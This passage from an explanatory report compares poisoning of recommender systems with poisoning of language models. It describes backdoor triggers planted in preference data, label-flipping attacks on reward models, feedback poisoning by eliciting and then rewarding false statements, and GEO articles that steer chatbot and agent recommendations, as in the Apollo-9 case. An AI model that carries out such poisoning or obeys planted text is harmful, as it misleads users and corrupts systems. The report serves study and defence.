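At 0.1%, the planted mention appears only about 3% of the time, so the reward model would rarely have one to favour. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the example answers and the comparisons from different sources, so that an attacker has to tamper with both. But 5.3% is unlikely to be a general limit, since the chatbot in Wu and colleagues' test went from below 1% to 93%.

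A chatbot that mentioned Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would soon attract attention. A trigger makes the attack less obvious. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset. They added "What do you think?" to the end of each altered prompt and worked a target, such as Starbucks, into the preferred reply. They then trained 22 language models on the altered dataset with DPO and measured how much more often each one mentioned the target when a prompt ended with the phrase. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points. Without the phrase, most models mentioned the target about as often as models trained on clean data did.

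Larger models weren't reliably safer. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. For Llama 2, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Fu and colleagues also found that the effect could spread to trigger phrases absent from the poisoned data, so searching the dataset for one suspicious phrase may not reveal every phrase that triggers the behaviour.

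An attacker has less control over a chatbot's trigger than over a recommender's. In the BadRec attack, a seller could add the trigger word "Ethereal" to the title of any product they wanted to promote. A chatbot's trigger is in the user's prompt, so an attacker who wants to influence strangers needs a phrase that those strangers are likely to type anyway.

It is unclear whether DPO makes any of this harder. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* compares, in theory, how many records an attacker must add to impose a chosen behaviour under DPO and under RLHF. The analysis suggests that DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than RLHF does, especially when the chosen behaviour is far from that model. It assumes the attacker knows the whole system and can write replies with almost any embedding they need, and it uses simplified models that compute scores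 as weighted sums of features. Even if the tendency holds for real chatbots, it offers limited protection, since the most vulnerable models in *PoisonBench* were trained with DPO.

### How does this compare with a shop?

Only 70 annotators labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in the full version of the safety dataset that Wu and colleagues used. If they divided the work equally, four annotators would have labelled nearly 6% of the data, and one would have labelled about 1.4%, almost five times the share that was enough to control the reward model.

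That annotator would have to give false answers to about a fifth of their comparisons, and couldn't pick the best ones from the whole dataset as the attacker in the experiment did. But the repeated answers would help, because even a random share of the data would probably include many comparisons close to the target. Taking a majority vote among several annotators would make the attack harder, but keeping every answer as a separate record might not. In tests on artificial data, Kusaka and colleagues found that the number of answers per pair made little difference to the share of labels an attacker had to flip, and that more answers let the attacker get closer to the intended reward model.

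Supplying the same share of the data at a large shop would take far more accounts. An attacker who posted ten reviews from each account would need 6,000 accounts to supply 6% of a million reviews. But promoting a new kettle might take only a handful of accounts, because the attacker needs to outweigh only the few reviews that affect its rank.

The table compares a typical recommender that learns from reviews with two ways of training a chatbot.

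| | Recommender trained on reviews | Chatbot trained by hired annotators | Chatbot trained on users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the data? | Customers and sellers | A limited group of workers | Anyone with an account |
| Does the attacker flip labels or add records? | Mostly adds records | Mostly gives false labels | Adds records |
| Does the attacker write the text? | Yes | Usually not | Not directly, but the attacker's prompt can steer it |
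| Can the attacker see the result and try again? | Yes, often quickly | Can see it, but may not get another chance | Yes, after each update |
| Do the scores rank items directly? | Usually | No, they train the model that writes the answers | No |
| Can the platform check labels against written rules? | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Does the model learn each user's tastes? | Often | Usually not | Usually not |

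A chatbot developer can tell annotators that instructions for making a weapon are worse than a refusal, and a supervisor can then recognise a label that breaks the rule, whereas there is no such rule for which kettle a customer should like. Written rules may still help less than one would expect, because many safety comparisons may be close calls. The honestly trained reward model in RankPoison's tests picked the safer reply in only 70% of test pairs, while the models trained on Amazon comments predicted the higher-rated comment about 92% of the time. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that safety comparisons are often harder to judge. RankPoison's second step favours close comparisons, where an honest annotator might have chosen either reply.

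In a shop's reviews, a comment can reveal that someone flipped the star rating, but an attacker who writes a whole fake review can make the comment and rating match.

Attackers in both settings can check their results. A seller can look up where a product ranks, though a personalised site may rank it differently for different people. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that someone attacking a chatbot can send test prompts to the finished model and count the desired replies. The seller can try again more easily, by posting another review the next day. An annotator attacking a chatbot has to wait for the developer to collect new comparisons, and may have left the project by then.

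### Chatbots that learn from their users

Much of this contrast disappears when a chatbot learns from its own users. *LLM Hypnosis* describes providers, such as OpenAI, that periodically update their models with feedback from ordinary users as well as paid annotators. An attacker can therefore submit feedback as a user, without being hired as an annotator.

Users can't write a chatbot's replies, but they can prompt it to say what they want. In the experiments, the attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and, depending on the result, say either that an invented animal called a wag lives in Africa or that no such species exists. Whenever the chatbot gives the false statement, the attacker gives it a thumbs-up. The coin flip matters because training would change little if the chatbot already gave the false statement every time, and the attacker would have nothing to reward if it never did.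 GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, so the prompt can elicit it even from a much stronger model than those trained in the experiments.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 simulated feedback records, 200 of them poisoned. They mainly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of pairs. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the invented animals, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. The rate was 65% if the attacker had also added a question such as "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt, and 97% if the attacker could put records directly into the training data.

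The reported figure with DPO was only 11%, or about 16% if the 11% is a rise from the starting level. This is far lower than the KTO result, though the researchers call the two comparable.

The attack was also much weaker when the chatbot had to answer in its own words. Even after training on 10,000 records, half of them poisoned, it gave planted answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned records, the model wrote code with the planted security flaw in 60% of open-ended tests. It may be easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to teach it a new false fact.

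The number of poisoned records mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the original model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned records mixed with 10,000 clean ones, it did so 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that most clean feedback concerns other subjects and does little to counteract the poisoned records. A large dataset may therefore give much less protection than its size suggests. But the experiments used simulated logs and small open models, and a commercial provider may filter feedback in ways they didn't include.

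Attackers could also poison preference data through public forums. The larger dataset in *Best-of-Venom* comes from Reddit, where votes on comments decide which reply in each pair is marked as preferred. It has about nine pairs per question, so one planted comment with enough votes could be the preferred reply in several of them. Baumgärtner and colleagues added their records to the finished dataset instead of posting on Reddit, but someone who wrote comments praising a drink and upvoted them from fake accounts would be doing much the same as a seller who posts fake reviews.

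The distinction between the two threats is less clear for Amazon's shopping assistant, a chatbot trained partly on customer reviews, because a seller can contribute text to its training data without comparing or rating its replies.

### Does the model or the source of the data matter more?

Who can attack depends more on the source of the data than on whether the model recommends products or answers questions. If a shop paid 70 people to compare its kettles, a few dishonest workers could do serious damage, as they could if they were paid to compare a chatbot's answers. A chatbot that learns from the public's ratings has to deal with fake accounts, as a shop does.

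The effect of the false data depends heavily on the model. Fu and colleagues altered the same share of the data for all 22 language models, and the effect ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 points. They suggest that differences in earlier training data, architecture and training methods may explain the range. The models trained in these chatbot experiments were all open and had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results don't show how easily an attacker could poison the leading commercial chatbots.

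The dataset's contents also matter, but existing experiments don't fully separate their effect from the model's. Poisoning the chatbot's reward model took far fewer flipped labels than poisoning the one for Amazon comments, but the chatbot's reward model was also a much larger network. Researchers could remove the repeated answers from the chatbot data and run the attack again. If flipping 0.3% of the labels were no longer enough, repetition would explain at least part of the gap.

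A developer who hires annotators can limit how much data each person supplies, even without knowing how vulnerable the next model will be. But when the public supplies the data, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

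## What harm does it do, and is it happening on real platforms?

Sellers buy fake reviews in large numbers, and these reviews increase their sales. There is strong evidence from live shopping sites that fake reviews mislead the people who read them. There is no such evidence that they change what a trained recommender shows, or that anyone has designed them to exploit a particular recommender. The best evidence for those two claims concerns fake clicks and page views.

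### Do fake reviews mislead shoppers?

In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes a black market for reviews that operates openly. Sellers use platforms such as Facebook to offer free products or commissions in exchange for five-star reviews, and specialised websites coordinate paid reviewers or bots. Osborne cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers.

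Platforms publish some figures on what they block. Amazon said it stopped more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. Yelp's software filters out about 16% of its reviews, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*. These numbers don't show how many fakes get through, and they rise when a platform makes its filter stricter, even if fraud hasn't increased.

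*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) measured how fake reviews affect sales on Amazon. The researchers collected data by hand from the groups where sellers buy reviews, then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices. Ratings and review counts rose briefly when sellers bought reviews. Because sellers might buy advertising at the same time, the researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the reviews, and found that manipulating ratings greatly increased sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' ratings fell and they received more one-star reviews, which suggests that many of them were poor.

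Another experiment estimated what shoppers lose to fake reviews by having 10,000 UK adults shop for headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners on a site resembling Amazon. The fake reviews led people to choose worse products and cost them more than 12 cents for every dollar they spent, Gizmodo reported. Each person chose from a page of five products, so the loss came from reading the reviews, not from a recommender's ranking.

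### Do fakes change what live recommenders show?

A fake review can affect a ranking even if no model is trained on its text. Many shops use star ratings directly in their search rankings, so a higher average moves a product up. Misled customers also buy the product, and the recommender learns from their purchases. Because these purchases come from real people, neither filtering out fake accounts nor deleting the review removes them.

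*Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites work by Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas showing that fake reviews can influence a business's online visibility. But it describes manipulation as underexplored in review systems that favour popular items, where more visibility brings more ratings, which in turn increase visibility. The sales effect on Amazon could include some of this feedback, but the study doesn't separate it from the effect on readers.

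The most direct test is the fake-visit study described earlier, in which Yang, Gong and Cai attacked the live "people also viewed" features of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. These features probably learn from simple counts of joint visits. The researchers calculated which items to link to each target and how many fake visits to make for each link.

On YouTube, the researchers promoted 20 videos for three weeks, using one computer and a service costing about $10 a month that disguised its location. On average, each video ended up in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The lists took a day or two to change. On Yelp, the average target restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others. eBay gave more weight to registered users, so the researchers opened ten fake accounts there. They didn't try to manipulate lists based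 on purchases, because buying the items would have cost too much. The study dates from 2017, and the platforms have probably changed their systems since.

Fraudsters use a similar method on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. They click on popular products and a low-quality one, so that the recommender suggests the low-quality product to people interested in the popular ones. Li, Li and colleagues described this as a new attack in *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (2021). Yu, Wang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Alibaba, called it a common form of fraud on Taobao in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (2023).

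Yu and colleagues studied about 3.1 million links between Taobao customers and products. Experts had labelled 0.62% of the links, or about 19,000, as fraudulent and 3.53% as legitimate. The rest were unlabelled, so the data shows that fraud occurs but not how common it is. The experiments tested ways of detecting fraudulent clicks and didn't measure how much those clicks changed the products' rankings.

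### Has anyone optimised text against a live recommender?

There seems to be no public record of anyone writing reviews or product descriptions specifically to poison a live recommender's training. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders can't see a platform's training data, and a company that discovered such an attack would have good reasons to keep quiet.

Some poisoning probably happens by accident. A seller who buys 200 five-star reviews to impress shoppers also adds 200 false records to the training data of any model the platform trains on those reviews, even if the seller doesn't know the model exists. But ordinary fake reviews aren't optimised to manipulate a model, and copied praise barely changed a recommender's predictions in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues.

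Firms openly optimise text to influence chatbots that recommend products. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing material that AI systems are likely to use in their answers. It can be honest, as when a company makes its product specifications easier to find, but it can also be a black-box attack carried out by trial and error. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese industry, describes how firms ask chatbots the questions that customers are likely to ask, publish articles that mention the client, then repeat the questions and adjust the articles until the client appears in the answers.

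A boiler manufacturer in Qingdao paid a GEO firm for six months, during which it came top when people asked various AI assistants to recommend a boiler. The firm had posted AI-written articles from thousands of accounts, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026). China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), and that one provider guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform.

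Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this market. The Star cites an estimate of $5.1 billion for China alone in 2025. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites a forecast that the GEO market will grow by 33% a year to reach $7.3 billion in 2031. That would put it at about $1.3 billion in 2025. Both figures may include honest work.

### A test case: the wristband that didn't exist

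In March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider had used fake articles to get chatbots to recommend an invented product, the Apollo-9 wristband. It supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and could measure blood sugar. The evidence suggests that the articles influenced the chatbots without changing their training, although many reports called this data poisoning.

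According to Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, a written version of CCTV's report, the insider used GEO software to write promotional articles and published two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot repeated the invented features and said the wristband would suit older people. Its source was one of the articles published that morning.

Over three days, the insider published 11 more articles: eight supposed expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. Two chatbots then included the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists when asked to recommend a smart health wristband. This test was harder than asking about the Apollo-9 by name, because the Apollo-9 had to compete with every real product, while no honest pages about the Apollo-9 existed to compete with the fake ones.

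Like the retrieval-based recommenders described earlier, many chatbots search for relevant text before they answer. Several details suggest that the fake articles reached them this way:

- **Speed.** A fake article affected an answer within two hours, far too soon for a developer to have retrained and released a large model.
- **The listed source.** The first chatbot's own references led to the fake article.
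- **Recovery.** Within days of the broadcast, most chatbots had changed their answers to say that the product wasn't real, according to The Star. Some users were still getting the recommendation a day after the show.

The evidence for retrieval is slightly weaker for the two later recommendations, because CCTV didn't report which sources those chatbots used. An executive at the People's Daily website told Beijing Youth Daily that AI companies often collect pages in advance, clean them and weight them differently, and that the references a user sees may not include everything that shaped the answer. But adding a page to a searchable collection doesn't retrain the model. Alibaba said such techniques hadn't affected its Qwen model's core reasoning, and ByteDance said its chatbot was unaffected (Cheng, 2026, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*).

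News coverage often confused the two. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026) said that marketing firms had poisoned "AI training data". The security writer Bruce Schneier used a similar label in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website. The journalist found leading chatbots repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, which is also too soon for training to explain it.

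Caixin Global supports its account of the risk with Anthropic's finding that 250 malicious documents can distort a language model, but that finding doesn't explain the wristband case. The researchers put the documents into the models' training data, and the models then produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

As with an edited product page, the damage is easier to undo if no model has trained on the fake text. But fake text that chatbots cite can later become training data. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology warned in Beijing Youth Daily of a "synthetic consensus", in which AI-written articles repeat one another, chatbots cite them, and developers later train new models on the results.

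### Who loses when a ranking is false?

A rough way to compare harms is

expected harm = people affected × chance that each acts × loss to each person who acts

Suppose an attack shows a poor kettle to 40,000 people, or 0.4% of a shop's ten million users, and 2% of them buy it for $40. If each of the 800 buyers loses 12 cents per dollar spent, as in the UK experiment, they lose $4.80 each and $3,840 together. If they would otherwise have bought another kettle at the same price, honest sellers lose $32,000 in revenue. The real loss per buyer could be quite different, because a false ranking misleads people differently from a false review.

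Few people would complain about losing $4.80. An honest seller would notice fewer orders but couldn't easily tell whether the cause was fraud, the season or a better competitor. No single recommendation would look wrong, since it isn't unusual for a mediocre kettle to rank third out of ten. Only the platform could see the harm, because that would require comparing the list with the one an unpoisoned model would have produced.

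Sellers who lose out may then start cheating. Osborne argues that honest businesses with no other recourse are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. The head of one GEO firm told CCTV that every merchant hopes others won't poison AI answers while doing it themselves. The same person offered to smear competitors, so merchants can also pay to have rivals demoted.

One answer from a poisoned chatbot can do more damage than one bad recommendation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* warns that altered preference data could lead language models to produce biased or harmful content. If a chatbot tells someone to mix two dangerous cleaning products, the person could be seriously hurt, and a screenshot of the answer would be enough to show that something had gone wrong.

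But most of the chatbot attacks described earlier only made chatbots praise Coca-Cola or write longer answers, which cost paying customers slightly more. Those losses are small, widespread and hard to notice, like the kettle buyers' losses. The harm therefore depends less on the type of system than on what people do with its output.

### When a recommendation is dangerous

Some products can hurt people who trust them. The Apollo-9 supposedly measured blood sugar without a blood sample. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration warned people not to rely on watches or rings marketed as doing this, because a wrong reading could lead someone with diabetes to take the wrong dose of insulin. Beijing Youth Daily found that makers of health products and therapy devices are among the most eager customers for GEO, partly because their profit margins are high. It also mentions invented experts presented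 as doctors from leading hospitals.

The harm from misleading news is harder to assess. One article may do little harm, but a recommender can show it to millions of people and then favour similar articles for those who click. *Hijacking online reviews* cites an experiment in which a single malicious bot influenced a group's decisions indirectly through a recommender. False financial information can cause larger individual losses. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that listed companies meet with vendors before publishing their earnings, and that the vendors guarantee the companies' version will reach 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about the results. The guarantee is a sales claim, and the method again targets retrieved pages.

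Programmers build applications from packages that other people have written, and a package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that uses it. If a recommender ranked a malicious package above a genuine one, a single installation could expose all of a company's customers. In the formula above, few people would act on the recommendation, but the loss from each action could be very large.

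When an AI agent shops for someone, a poisoned recommendation is more likely to lead to a purchase. An agent with permission to pay may order a dubious kettle that a person might have scrolled past. Lian warned that once AI systems can use payment tools and code repositories, contaminated content will affect what they do as well as what they say.

*SafeGEO* (2026) tested how easily product text can steer recommendation agents. With an agent built on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the target product reached the top three 3.2% of the time without manipulation and 3.4% of the time after a truthful rewrite. Eight kinds of manipulative text, including selective comparisons and supposedly independent buyer's guides, raised the rate to between 75% and 84%. Two measures of the recommendations' overall quality fell by only about two to seven percentage points, so an operator monitoring those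 averages would have little warning.

This was an experiment, and the agent read the altered text at the time of use. Designers could make an agent safer than a hurried shopper by having it check several independent sources or ask for approval before buying anything expensive.

### Do fake-review laws cover poisoning?

The US, the UK and the EU all ban fake reviews.

| | Main rule | What it requires | Examples of enforcement |
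|---|---|---|---|
| US | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024 | Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product, including AI-written ones | Warning letters to ten companies in December 2025 |
| UK | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025 | Nobody may submit or commission fake reviews, and sites that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep fakes out | Google and Amazon promised stronger action in 2025, after investigations under earlier law |
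| EU | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with rules on reviews that have applied since May 2022 | Traders may not submit or commission fake reviews, or say that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check | In a 2022 check of 223 websites, authorities couldn't confirm that 144 were doing enough to ensure their reviews were genuine |

The FTC can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the US ban on fake reviews, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The rules differ mainly in how they treat platforms. The US ban generally exempts sites that merely host fake reviews, while the UK makes sites responsible for preventing them. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a business interest in letting fake reviews remain, according to Osborne, but it has made no finding against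 the company.

These laws target deception, so they cover a fake review whether its author wants to persuade a shopper or poison a model. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the review changed a recommender. Some of the rules also cover hiding reviews. Removing honest complaints can distort training data as much as adding false praise. In an earlier US case, which *Reviews in motion* (2022) cites, the clothing company Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle allegations that it had blocked negative reviews.

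Other kinds of poisoning fit these laws less well. Fake clicks like those on Taobao aren't reviews, although more general laws on fraud or unfair competition may apply. A paid annotator who gives false preferences hasn't published a review either. A seller who rewrites a truthful description to suit a recommender may not be breaking any rule, even if the new wording raises the product's ranking.

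Two EU laws come closer to covering these attacks. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks from their services, including their recommenders, and to consider how deliberate manipulation could make those risks worse. The AI Act names data poisoning and requires developers of high-risk systems to protect against it, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary shopping recommenders. China has no specific law on generative engine optimization (GEO), but its internet regulator has made "AI data poisoning" a priority in an enforcement campaign, according to Beijing Youth Daily.

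None of the three sets of fake-review rules expressly requires a platform to retrain its recommender after removing fake reviews. A platform could delete every review a regulator objected to and keep using the model trained on them.
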